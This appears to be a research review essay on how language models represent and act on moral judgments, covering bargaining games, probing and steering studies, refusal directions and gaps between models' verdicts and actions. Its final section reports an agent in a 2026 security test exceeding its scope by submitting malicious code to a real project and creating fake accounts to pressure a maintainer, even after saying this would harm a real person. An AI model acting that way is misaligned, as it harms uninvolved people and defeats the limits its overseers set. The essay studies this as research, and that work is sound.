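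Researchers can try to keep a model from recognising a game by changing its story. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites work in which a new story sharply changed a model's strategy even though the payoffs stayed the same. If so, a single pair of values for α and β can't describe the model. It can't fully describe people either. When Henrich's team ran a game about contributing to a common pot among the Orma of Kenya, the players recognised it as *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools, and gave generously. To be like people, a model would have to change its behaviour in the same direction as they do when given the same stories.

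Another option is to invent games. *General Social Agents* (2025) used prompts based on economists' theories of how people weigh their own payoffs against other people's. The researchers tuned a set of simulated people on published two-player games, then used them to predict behaviour in three-player games that were not in the model's training text. The approach worked there too, so a model can succeed in such games without having read the results. But the prompts supplied the preferences, so the experiment shows that a model can apply a stated concern for others to an unfamiliar game. It doesn't show whether a model would act on that concern unprompted.

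The experiment by Falk and colleagues would be a good one to disguise. Suppose two cousins inherit a boat, and a buyer will pay $10,000 if both of them sign. One cousin fills in the contract and takes $8,000. In one version, the buyer's form also allowed an even split. In the other, the only alternative was for that cousin to take everything. People in the other cousin's position should be more willing to sign in the second version. A model that only recognised an unequal split would treat the two versions alike.

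### Nothing to lose

A person who rejects $2 gives up real money, but a model loses nothing by rejecting an offer and gains nothing by accepting one, so its choices can't show that it is willing to give up money. An α calculated from those choices describes the player the model is portraying. The choices therefore aren't evidence that a model is principled if it rejects low offers, or greedy if it accepts everything.

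The same choice can also have different causes. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) used the ultimatum game to study altruism in Llama 3.3 70B, trying to make the responder more altruistic through prompts and by adjusting the model's internal activity. Across their four tasks, these adjustments often worked better than a simple instruction to play a certain character, though the advantage was smaller against more elaborate prompts. However, a responder's rejection rate is hard to interpret as a measure of altruism. Accepting 10 out of 100 leaves the proposer with 90, so an altruist should be happy to accept. Frequent rejection could reflect a dislike of inequality or a wish to punish, and frequent acceptance could reflect kindness or greed.

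When a language model bargains for someone else, its refusals cost that person money, but people seem willing to let it refuse. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, ran two experiments with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States, paying participants extra if they correctly guessed how most others would rate an action. Participants rated it no less appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on a person's behalf than for the person to reject it directly. They also considered it more appropriate for a person to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a human.

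A user may not have wanted a refusal even if other people find it appropriate. Someone short of money may prefer $20 to a point of principle, and an agent that refuses on their behalf has to account for this. In *BehaviorBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the overall spread of people's lowest acceptable offers almost perfectly after seeing their other choices, but its predictions for individuals were still off by an average of $14 out of $100.

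## What probing finds inside the models

Ratings and bargaining games measure only a model's output. A model that accepts $1 out of $100 might still internally represent the offer as unfair. Researchers can check this in open models, because they can record and change the numbers a model computes between receiving a text and answering.

### How to train and read a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher writes pairs of sentences that differ in the property of interest, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The model processes each sentence, and the researcher either averages one layer's hidden states across the sentence or keeps only the last one, which gives one list of numbers per sentence. Training then finds weights for these numbers that make their weighted sum high for sentences about wrongs and low for the others. The researcher repeats this for every layer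 and tests each probe on new pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers: (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) for the betrayal and (0.1, 0.3, 0.4) for the greeting. If the probe's weights were 2, −1 and 0, the totals would be 1.6 and −0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 would separate the two sentences. Real hidden states are much longer, with 2,048 numbers each in one small model that researchers often study. A probe on that many numbers could sort a few hundred training sentences perfectly even if someone had labelled them at random, so its accuracy is informative only on new sentences.

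High accuracy on new sentences doesn't show what the probe is detecting. "Betrayed" is a rarer and more emotional word than "greeted", and a probe could rely on either difference instead of a moral one. High accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, even though the hand doesn't use that information to move.

To find out what a model uses, researchers change its internal activity and see whether its answer changes. In the example, the weights 2, −1 and 0 define a direction. Removing that direction turns the two hidden states into (0.26, 0.52, 0.4) and (0.14, 0.28, 0.4). The probe's total is now 0 for both, so it no longer distinguishes them. If the model also stops treating betrayal as worse than greeting, its judgment depended on something along that direction.

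Researchers can also add a direction to the model's activity, which they call steering, or copy part of the activity from when the model reads one sentence into its reading of another. Steering is weaker evidence than removal that a model uses a direction, because adding the direction may change an answer even if the model doesn't normally use it. Large changes of any kind disturb a model, so a good experiment includes random changes for comparison.

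### A moral direction in BERT

*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) reported the first "moral direction" in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The researchers studied BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?", had the model convert each question into a list of numbers, and computed the direction along which the lists varied most. This direction accounted for about a quarter of the variation and ran roughly from things people should do to things they shouldn't. The researchers could then score any new phrase by its position along this direction.

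Schramowski and colleagues also asked 29 students 117 yes-or-no questions, many of which put a verb in context (such as "kill" and "kill time"). BERT's scores correlated well with the share of students who answered yes and with the answers of a separate online group. Nobody had trained BERT to make moral judgments, so this was early evidence that learning to predict words can produce a usable ranking of right and wrong.

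However, the researchers chose verbs that earlier work had placed at the good end, the bad end or the middle of a scale, so it's unsurprising that the verbs differed mainly in how good or bad they were. That difference might reflect how pleasant the words are as much as how moral the acts are. Killing, stealing and lying are also among the acts that people most often call wrong in writing, so BERT could have learned these norms from direct statements rather than indirect traces.

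### Loaded words first, context later

Checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, can show when such distinctions form. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, a small open base model. In each step, the model processes about two million tokens before its numerical weights are adjusted.

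One set of sentence pairs swapped a morally loaded word for a neutral one, as in the betrayal example. In another, the act stayed the same and the moral difference came from its context. For example, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him, and a man gives his last loaf of bread to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. Two further sets tested sentiment and grammar.

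| What the probe had to distinguish | Step at which average accuracy reached 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from counting words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded and neutral words | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Positive and negative sentiment | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Better and worse acts that depend on context | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Correct and incorrect grammar | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

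The figure of 5,000 steps is approximate. It ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on how the researcher split the pairs between training and testing. Even 1,000 steps amount to about two billion tokens.

The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the word counts from each sentence, without the model. Ranking the four sets by this accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by timing. The timing may therefore reflect how easy each set is to sort, and doesn't by itself show that the model learned about context.

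Reblitz-Richardson relies instead on a harder test. The context pairs came in four types, each varying one thing: the motive, the recipient, the consequence or the people's roles. A probe trained on three types had to sort the fourth, which shared almost none of their key words. In the finished model, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for word counting. Across the early checkpoints, its accuracy rose mainly between steps 2,000 and 9,000, then levelled off at about 82%.

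A sense of which words are unpleasant could explain some of this, since "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" all have negative associations. It explains the loaf of bread example less well, because the unpleasant word, "hungry", belongs to the better act. The result is good evidence that a small base model combines an act with its context before anyone trains it on moral feedback. But feeding the hungry is one of the most frequently stated duties, so the result provides little evidence about whether models learn duties that people leave unsaid.

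### Stories and slogans

Once a probe is nearly always right, its accuracy can't reveal further changes in the model. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also measured how much random noise could be added to the hidden states before the probe's accuracy fell below 60%. The representation is fragile if a little noise is enough to cause that drop.

Reblitz-Richardson used this measure to compare three kinds of extra training, each starting from the checkpoint at step 1,000. One copy of the model trained on fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen, another on repetitive statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and a third on writing by Darwin, as a control without moral lessons. The best probe for loaded words was 74 or 75% accurate in all three. But the representations were most fragile in the copy trained on repetitive statements, where they tolerated an average noise level of 5.6,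 compared with 7.4 for the stories and 6.9 for Darwin.

Part of this difference was an artefact, because the copy trained on statements had hidden states with slightly smaller values, which the same amount of noise disturbs more. When Reblitz-Richardson used a more precise measure and scaled the noise to the size of the values, that copy still scored lowest, at 1.4, compared with 1.8 and 1.9 for the copies trained on the two natural texts. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between stories and statements barely excluded zero, running from 0.01 to 0.91.

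Repetition is a more likely cause of the difference than any advantage of stories over rules in teaching morality, since Darwin's prose left the representations about as robust as the fairy tales did. The model's average penalty for errors in predicting the statements fell from 5.5 to 1.0, which suggests that it had largely memorised them, while its penalty for the stories barely fell (from 4.3 to 4.0). None of the three texts raised the probe's accuracy above the roughly 80% it had reached before the extra training.

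The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether models learn what stories show but don't state. A more direct test would compare models trained on two collections of stories in the same style. In one collection, guests leave a wedding when they discover that the bride and groom are siblings, and in the other, they leave because the roof is leaking. If only the first collection improved a probe's ability to recognise marriages between siblings as wrong, the model would have learned something from the guests' reactions that no narrator had said.

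### How the moral categories are arranged

A follow-up by the same researcher, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compares the directions of six probes, one for each category of moral foundations theory. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average for the moral categories was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. For six nonmoral properties, including tense, topic and sentiment, it was 0.013, an angle of about 89 degrees.

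The moral categories therefore have something in common inside the model, but it might not be morality. Betrayal and desecration are also upsetting, and the study didn't compare them with topics that are upsetting but morally neutral, such as earthquakes and illness.

Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will form one group, and that loyalty, authority and purity, which hold communities together, will form another. The probes showed no sign of this. At every layer, the predicted grouping ranked fourth or lower among the ten ways to divide six categories into two groups of three. The test was too weak to settle the matter, though, because with only ten possible groupings, even a perfect match would have given a p-value of 0.10. The most consistent pattern was that care and purity fell into the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, perhaps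 because both concern protecting something vulnerable.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports a different arrangement. In 12 of its 14 models, purity stood apart from the other categories, including care. Loyalty and authority lay close together in all 14, and fairness was usually closer to authority than to care. The two papers used different models, texts and measures of distance, so the pairing of care with purity may not hold for language models in general. Neither paper found the grouping the theory predicts.

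Even if purity does stand apart, that wouldn't settle whether people judge it by a separate moral system, as Haidt holds, or whether all moral judgment is about harm, as Gray holds. The paper presents its separate directions as support for theories with several moral domains, but they could also reflect differences in subject matter. Posts about purity probably mention sex, food and religion more often than posts about fairness do. A direction that picked out those subjects would set purity apart even if the model represented wrongness in the same way for every subject.

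### Features and steering

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* built its directions from short vignettes. Each direction is the average hidden state for one category minus the average for the others, or for breaches of ordinary social norms. The researchers then applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled by category. In a typical base model, a post about authority scored higher than a comparison post 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty did so 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Authority was the clearest category and loyalty the least clear, and the figures come from the layers where each direction worked best. Base models therefore carry some of this information, but directions built from tidy vignettes separate real writing only weakly.

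These directions existed before instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, but tuning changed them differently in each model. It made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B and purity more distinct in Mistral-7B, but made all five categories less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. The way an assistant represents a taboo internally may therefore reflect its developer's training as well as human writing.

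The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller components. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns many thousands of features and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. GPT-5.1 labelled each feature after reading the passages that activated it most, and people checked the labels.

Some features were clearly moral, such as one for descriptions of atrocities. Others were only loosely moral, such as a "care" feature that responded to descriptions of low-calorie food and an "authority" feature that responded to job titles such as "assistant professor". Only four of the 68 features the paper lists come under purity. They concern disease and immunity, praise for pious women, Christian education for children, and damage to health from things like chemicals in food, and none is about incest, corpses or eating pets.

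When the researchers steered the models along a category's direction, their answers to a moral questionnaire shifted in proportion to the strength of the steering in 68 of 70 combinations of model and category. Steering with ten features worked at least as well in 17 of 20 combinations. The directions can therefore influence the moral opinions a model expresses. But the questionnaire mostly covers general principles. Steering a model toward religion and hygiene could well make it agree that purity matters, and this wouldn't show that the same direction affects its judgment of a family that eats its dog.

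### The same parts for theft and bad manners

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for model components specific to moral judgment. They gave 14 open models unfinished sentences such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally", and the same sentences with the action changed, such as "Mocking" instead of "Comforting". They measured each model's moral judgment by subtracting the total probability of negative next words, such as "wrong", from that of positive ones, such as "right".

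They then ran the sentence about mocking again, but replaced the output of one attention head with its output from the sentence about comforting. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier words to the current one. If the verdict moved towards approval, the head had contributed to the judgment. They repeated this for every head and selected ten in each model.

A simple version of this search gives misleading results. In Llama-3.2-1B, almost all of the 512 heads had larger effects on moral sentences than on neutral ones, and the difference was significant for 442 of them. But the neutral sentences also had different endings and answer words, so this comparison alone does not show that most of the heads are specific to morality.

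Liga and colleagues therefore wrote new pairs in the same form, and five people who did not know the study's purpose checked them. Of the 227 pairs they kept, 80 were moral and 107 involved manners, prudence, taste or evidence. In one of these 107, someone greets or avoids the host of a party, and in another, someone inspects or forgets the tent before a camping trip. The other 40 described things, such as a good or bad harvest.

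The ten heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). The ratio was 0.90 when the sentences ended without the word "morally". Disabling the heads typically removed 23% of a model's preference for the better act in moral pairs and 28% in the others. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an established collection of moral test cases, disabling them removed more than a third of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, while disabling random heads removed 1 to 3%.

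These heads also matter outside judgments of conduct. Without the word "morally", they mattered as much for the difference between winning and losing a village raffle as for the difference between good and bad manners. They seem to help the model distinguish good things from bad ones when a person is involved.

Many features that had looked moral turned out to respond to the word "morally". They were 70 to 99% as active for phrases like "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for moral phrases. Without the word, they were nearly inactive even when the phrase described a cruel act. This is a good reason to test the features in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* with the same kind of control, but it doesn't refute that paper's findings, because its features came from different autoencoders and a different selection method. The autoencoders in the later study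 also captured little of the difference between the two versions in each pair, so they may have missed features that do track moral content.

The models could tell a moral matter from a breach of etiquette. When a sentence ended with "is a matter of", 81 to 92% of the time they gave the highest probability to the standard that the human raters chose. Removing the corresponding direction weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

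The distinction also appears between sentences on the same topic. In one pair of almost identical sentences, the first driver sets off without fastening a child's seatbelt and the second without fastening their own. People would usually call the first a moral failing and the second merely imprudent. A simple classifier of hidden states identified the moral version in 90% of 23 such comparisons.

These findings suggest a useful experiment on taboos, which don't fit neatly under any one of the standards. People call eating a dead pet immoral, but their reaction resembles distaste, and rules about flags and corpses partly resemble manners. A researcher could ask a model to complete "Eating the family's dead parrot is a matter of" and see whether it treats the act as a matter of morality, taste or politeness.

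The results may not extend to choices. When models had to choose between Option A and Option B, only six or seven of the 14 were affected more by disabling the ten heads than by disabling any of the random sets. A model may therefore use partly different components to call an act wrong and to avoid choosing it.

### What the test sentences leave out

Nearly all the sentences in these studies describe an explicit wrong, such as betraying a friend, mocking a child or telling a lie. The probes find the models' internal representations of words that people constantly use to condemn each other. Tacit intuitions more often concern acts whose descriptions, such as "they married" or "they ate dinner", don't signal that anything is wrong.

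Purity makes up 40 of the 240 loaded-word pairs in Reblitz-Richardson's study. By step 3,000, the purity probe classified all 16 test sentences correctly, though a sample that small is consistent with a true accuracy below 80%. But a sentence can state a degrading act as plainly as a theft. The moral pairs in the study by Liga and colleagues cover harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty but include no harmless taboos, so nobody yet knows whether the same heads would be involved in judging incest.

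Language models also wrote much of the material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the loaded-word pairs from handwritten examples. GPT-5-mini expanded the vignettes for *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* to about 200 per category, and people then reviewed them. A model asked for violations of purity will produce the kinds that are most common in text, so it is a poor source of intuitions that people seldom express. Its sentences may also be more uniform than those people write.

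*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* partially checks the six directions by estimating them again from 30 vignettes written by psychologists. The new directions were only slightly similar to the originals, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.21. Five vignettes per category are too few for a precise estimate, so the original directions could still be right, but the low figures show how much a direction can depend on the sentences used to estimate it.

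### A probe for an unstated intuition

A better test would use stories in which the moral difference comes from a combination of ordinary facts. Suppose a story begins "The family's parrot died on Saturday" or "The family's hen died on Saturday", and continues "They cooked it on Sunday" or "They buried it on Sunday". Most people would object only to cooking the parrot. None of the words expresses disapproval, and all four versions end with "Sunday", so a researcher can compare the model's hidden states at that word.

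The researcher could train a probe on ordinary wrongs such as theft and cruelty, then apply it to these stories. The scores in the table are invented. A higher score means that the model's hidden state is more similar to its hidden states for known wrongs.

| | Cooked it | Buried it |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Hen | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Replacing the hen with a parrot raises the score by 0.8 if the family cooks the bird and by 0.1 if they bury it. The 0.7 difference can't come from the word "parrot" or the word "cooked" alone.

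The parrot stew's high score could still come from surprise, since families rarely cook parrots. Gray and Keeney raised the same objection to the purity vignettes used in studies of people, and the same remedy applies here. The researcher needs equally odd stories that few people would condemn, such as one in which the family gives the parrot a funeral with a brass band. If those stories score as high as the stew, the probe is detecting strangeness rather than moral wrongness.

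A low score for the stew would be hard to interpret, because the model might represent taboos along a different direction from theft. A researcher could therefore train a second probe on several taboos and test it on another, much as Reblitz-Richardson trained on three types of context and tested on the fourth. The researcher should compare scores within matched stories rather than against a fixed threshold. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, some probes trained on short statements classified longer dilemmas little better than chance, but their directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart more than 90% of the time.

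People would have to rate the seriousness of the same stories, so that the researcher could check whether the probe ranks them in the same order. The stories would have to be new, and the model should be a base model with published training text, such as OLMo. The researcher could then search that text for explicit rules against eating pets. If the probe worked just as well for taboos that the text hardly ever states, that would be the best evidence so far that a model had learned an intuition from its traces in text.

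The last step is to remove the direction that the probe found and compare the effect with that of removing a random one. Researchers can measure the effect by asking the model whether the family did wrong, or by letting it continue the story, which is closer to how unstated intuitions appear in writing. If a neighbour in the story joins the family for dinner and asks what kind of bird it is, a model that still has the direction should be more likely than one without it to write that she puts down her fork.

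## What post-training changes and what models do when they act

If a base model writes that the neighbour puts down her fork, it has learned something about how people react to a parrot stew. But most people use assistants, not base models, and a user may ask an assistant for the recipe. Its response depends on what the base model learned and how post-training affected that.

### Drawing moral judgments out of base models

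Base models do badly when researchers ask them moral questions directly, because they have learned to continue documents rather than answer questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei got better answers from four base models by using an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization. It labels claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" true or false by searching for the set of labels that fits together best.

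The algorithm starts with random labels for a few claims and isn't given the correct ones. At each step, it labels a new claim or changes an existing label, then repairs any contradictions, such as A being better than B and B better than A. It then scores the whole set by how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck.

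Suppose the collection contains a bicycle theft, a man who kicks a cat, and the parrot stew. If all three are labelled "wrong", the model might give the labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. If the stew is relabelled "acceptable", the probabilities might be 0.85, 0.85 and 0.3. The sums of their logarithms are about −0.57 and −1.53, so the algorithm would label the stew "wrong".

Alizadeh and colleagues first tried this on 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday conduct. The coherent labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time for all four models. When asked directly, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than guessing, and the 70B version was right about 75% of the time. The chat versions of the two Llama models were about eight points better than the base versions, and showing chat models many labelled examples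 added little. The coherent labels were more accurate than all of these, and at least as accurate as chat models trained on human labels.

The table shows results from the ETHICS collection, where only the models trained on human labels did better.

| Kind of question | Base model | Asked directly | Coherent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday right and wrong | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Everyday right and wrong | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
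| Duties and fairness | Llama 3.1 8B | about 58% | about 80% |
| Duties and fairness | Llama 3.1 70B | just under 80% | 94% |
| Which experience is more pleasant | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Which experience is more pleasant | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |
| Which experience is more pleasant | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |

ETHICS tests utilitarian reasoning with questions about pleasantness, which depend on taste as much as morality. One question is whether it is nicer to play hide-and-seek with a little brother who giggles or with one who gets tired enough to nap.

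These results are good evidence that base models can predict many ordinary moral judgments before any training on moral feedback. Some of the success may come from having seen the answers in pretraining, since ETHICS has been public for years and memorised answers would also predict one another well. The 96% score from a model as small as Mistral 7B increases this concern. The questions also mostly concern norms that people do state, such as giving notice before leaving a job.

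The method could work less well for tacit intuitions because it favours labels that follow a general pattern. If nearly every wrong act in the collection hurts someone and nearly every harmless act is acceptable, "acceptable" may be the easiest label to predict for the parrot stew. The search could then miss the intuition that the stew is wrong even though it harms no one. A fairer test would include many harmless taboos, so that the label for each could be predicted from the others.

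Alizadeh and colleagues also used coherent labels to train a reward model, which scores replies during post-training. It agreed with people's judgments on 71 to 75% of new items, nearly as often as a reward model trained on human labels. A developer could therefore base much of an assistant's moral training on what the base model has already learned, though the assistant would also lack whatever the base model had not learned.

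### An old representation and a new refusal

Post-training could rewrite a base model's moral knowledge, or leave it in place and add new behaviour on top. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined this in OLMo-3 7B, whose developer has released copies saved throughout training.

Reblitz-Richardson used short stories, fables and the ETHICS collection to compute three directions in the model's hidden states, each separating moral from neutral text. Together, these directions served as the model's moral representation. After 1,000 training steps, the representation's cosine similarity with the fully trained version was already 0.869, and by the end of pretraining it was 0.999. The first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example replies, rotated the representation by about 40 degrees, and later stages hardly changed it.

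A linear probe separated moral from neutral text perfectly at all 25 checkpoints, before and after the turn. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training rotated the representation without rebuilding it. The evidence fits this well at a coarse level, but post-training could have changed how severely the model rates a parrot stew compared with a theft without affecting the probe's accuracy.

The decision to refuse a request, by contrast, came mostly from post-training. Reblitz-Richardson found the direction that separates requests the finished assistant refuses from those it accepts, and compared it with the direction for the same contrast in the base model. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.155. That is still well above the 0.01 or so expected for unrelated directions, so the base model had a weak precursor of the refusal decision.

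Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of closely matched requests to find out what this decision depends on. In one illustrative pair, the user wants help embezzling an employer's money in one request and managing it honestly in the other. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the model's activity from one request to the other and measured how far this moved two internal signals, one for refusing and one for moral disapproval.

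Copying more of the moral representation moved the disapproval signal further, up to 66% of the full effect, but the refusal signal levelled off at about 24%. Copying a single direction for perceived harm moved the refusal signal by 33%, so the rest of the moral representation seemed to add nothing. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation.

In OLMo-3, refusal seems to depend more on perceived harm than on moral content in general. But the causal test covered only this model, and an interval for the difference between the restricted and full effects included zero. The model also refused only about 17% of the most serious requests, so the finding is more about internal signals than behaviour.

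In a comparable test of Llama 3.1, by contrast, the moral representation accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgment, while harm alone accounted for 59% of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to draw on moral content broadly. The results for Qwen2.5 were inconclusive. In GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, refusal was correlated with harm, but the evidence doesn't show that harm caused it.

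This difference should matter most for harmless taboos. A model like OLMo-3 could represent eating a pet as wrong and still help, because it doesn't classify the request as harmful, while a model like Llama 3.1 might hesitate. Testing this would require pairs of requests that differ only in whether they break a harmless taboo, such as how to roast a rabbit from the butcher and how to roast the children's pet rabbit.

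### Condemning a taboo and helping with it

The second study in *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* found much the same combination in GPT-5's behaviour. The first study had compared models' verdicts on harmless taboos with people's. In the second, the researchers directly asked GPT-5, working as an agent, to help with such acts. It consistently condemned them but frequently helped anyway. It refused outright in a control scenario with openly malicious intent.

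The researchers regard this as a failure to turn moral judgment into restraint, and their view has some merit. Someone who recoils at eating a pet would find it hard to discuss how to cook it, so if a friend called the meal wrong and then cheerfully suggested a seasoning, we would doubt that the friend had meant it.

On the other hand, people often help with things they disapprove of because the choice belongs to someone else. A vegetarian waiter brings the steak, and a librarian fetches a novel she considers degrading. In the dead-dog case, the user hurts nobody and hasn't asked the model for permission. An assistant that refused to help with any harmless act that most people find repellent would impose the majority's disgust on everyone else, and the majority has later accepted many things that once disgusted it.

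People can also think an act is wrong without wanting to stop it. Far more of the Pennsylvania students thought the woman who cleaned her bathroom with a flag had acted wrongly than wanted to punish her. If GPT-5 considers the meal wrong but doesn't think it should be prevented, which would fit the models' answers in the first study, then helping with it doesn't clearly contradict that judgment.

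The control scenario can't show which view is right. A model that respected people's freedom in harmless matters would help with the dog and refuse to help someone with malicious plans. A model that had no such respect and refused only in response to signs of harm would do the same.

A better test would be a situation where nobody has chosen to break the taboo. Suppose a user asks a household agent to plan the week's dinners from what is in the freezer. The inventory lists peas, bread and a rabbit, and the family calendar mentions the death of Clover, the children's rabbit, whose body is in the freezer until the ground thaws enough to bury her. The user hasn't decided to eat Clover, so respecting the user's freedom doesn't require the agent to put her on the menu. If the agent plans a rabbit casserole, just as it would with a rabbit from the butcher, the intuition isn't guiding its actions.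 If it leaves Clover out but provides a recipe when the user insists, its helpfulness looks more like respect for the user's choice.

Respect for harmless choices is a reasonable defence of what GPT-5 did, but nobody has yet shown that it was the cause. The result is still a reason not to assume that a model will act on its moral verdicts. For example, a restaurant owner might be wrong to assume that an ordering agent that had called eating pets wrong would object to an unusual meat.

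### Do people do any better?

Like language models, people do not always make choices that match their stated values. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about ten broad values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. They then gave them dilemmas based on Reddit posts, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. The importance people gave a value on the questionnaire correlated at only 0.41 with how often they chose actions expressing it, and the correlation for models was 0.32.

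So models were a little worse than people at choosing in line with their declared values, but people weren't good at it either. The measure is also rough, because someone can value tradition highly and still think the traditional option is bad advice for a graduate student with a difficult supervisor. And choosing an answer to someone else's dilemma is only a little closer to acting than stating a value is.

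The models differed from people more clearly in how closely they resembled one another. Their choices across the ten values had correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models, whereas correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. If many people delegate similar decisions to these models, the same gap between judgment and action could appear in many households.

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* points out that the reverse is also possible, since someone may be terrible at understanding reasons and yet disposed to do the right thing. This is close to how tacit intuitions work in people. A student who can't explain what is wrong with eating the dog will still not eat it. GPT-5 could presumably explain the objection better than the student and still help someone cook the dog.

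### The same base model, trained twice

Whether a model acts on its judgment depends partly on how its developer trained it. Reblitz-Richardson's study of models under pressure, which included the hospital worker tempted to falsify waiting times, compared two assistants built from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Meta trained one, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained the other, Tulu 3.

For each of 586 scenarios, the study measured how much more probability a model gave to the wrong option when acting than when judging, then subtracted the same difference for a version of the scenario without the pressure. The resulting gap averaged 2.8 percentage points for Meta's model and 0.1 for Tulu 3. Meta's figure is small, but the difference between the models was statistically clear and can't come from pretraining, which they shared. Tulu 3 had no detectable gap after only the first stage of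 its post-training. The study didn't identify which part of Meta's procedure caused the larger gap.

Even when nothing was at stake, later training on preferences between replies made OLMo-3 and Tulu 3 lean slightly further towards the advantageous but wrong option when they acted than when they judged. The shift was 1.1 points for OLMo-3 and 1.7 points for Tulu 3.

Reasoning about the stakes before acting mostly moved models towards rules stated in the scenario. In a further set of scenarios, following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS towards the rule. It moved Meta's Llama model towards contacting the approver, and the effect was only about a seventh of its usual size in that model.

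This is discouraging for tacit intuitions, because they have no written rule. If an agent planning dinners has instructions to avoid waste and use up the meat first, thinking carefully about them may make it more likely to cook Clover. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) likewise found, across 4,941 scenarios, that explicit reasoning did not close the gap between the values models stated and the dialogue they then wrote. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than intervening in the reasoning.

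### When nobody mentions the norm

Most tests of moral behaviour remind the model that morality is at issue, if only by asking whether an act is wrong, but ordinary tasks don't. To study something closer to an unstated aversion, researchers had nine models make 7,201 driving decisions with animals or rocks in the way. All the models consistently avoided rocks, so they understood the task. But GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals, while the much older GPT-4o-mini ran over 98.8%.

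The prompt in these runs mentioned expectations of moral behaviour. Without that mention, models almost always drove over the animals. They also did so much more often when their reasoning was turned off. They were more likely to spare farm animals than wild ones, which suggests that some of their caution was about damaging property.

The better models could act on an aversion to killing animals, but mostly did so when the prompt hinted that they should. A human driver doesn't need a reminder to avoid a hedgehog on an empty road. People playing a video game might well drive over it, though, and a model may treat a simulated road as a game. Even so, the effect of the hint matters because users would rarely think to give one for a tacit intuition.

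### An agent that knew better

A more serious case involved a norm that everyone states. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against misuse off. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

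In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They stopped the model just before the attack and edited the summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

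With about four additions, the model said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

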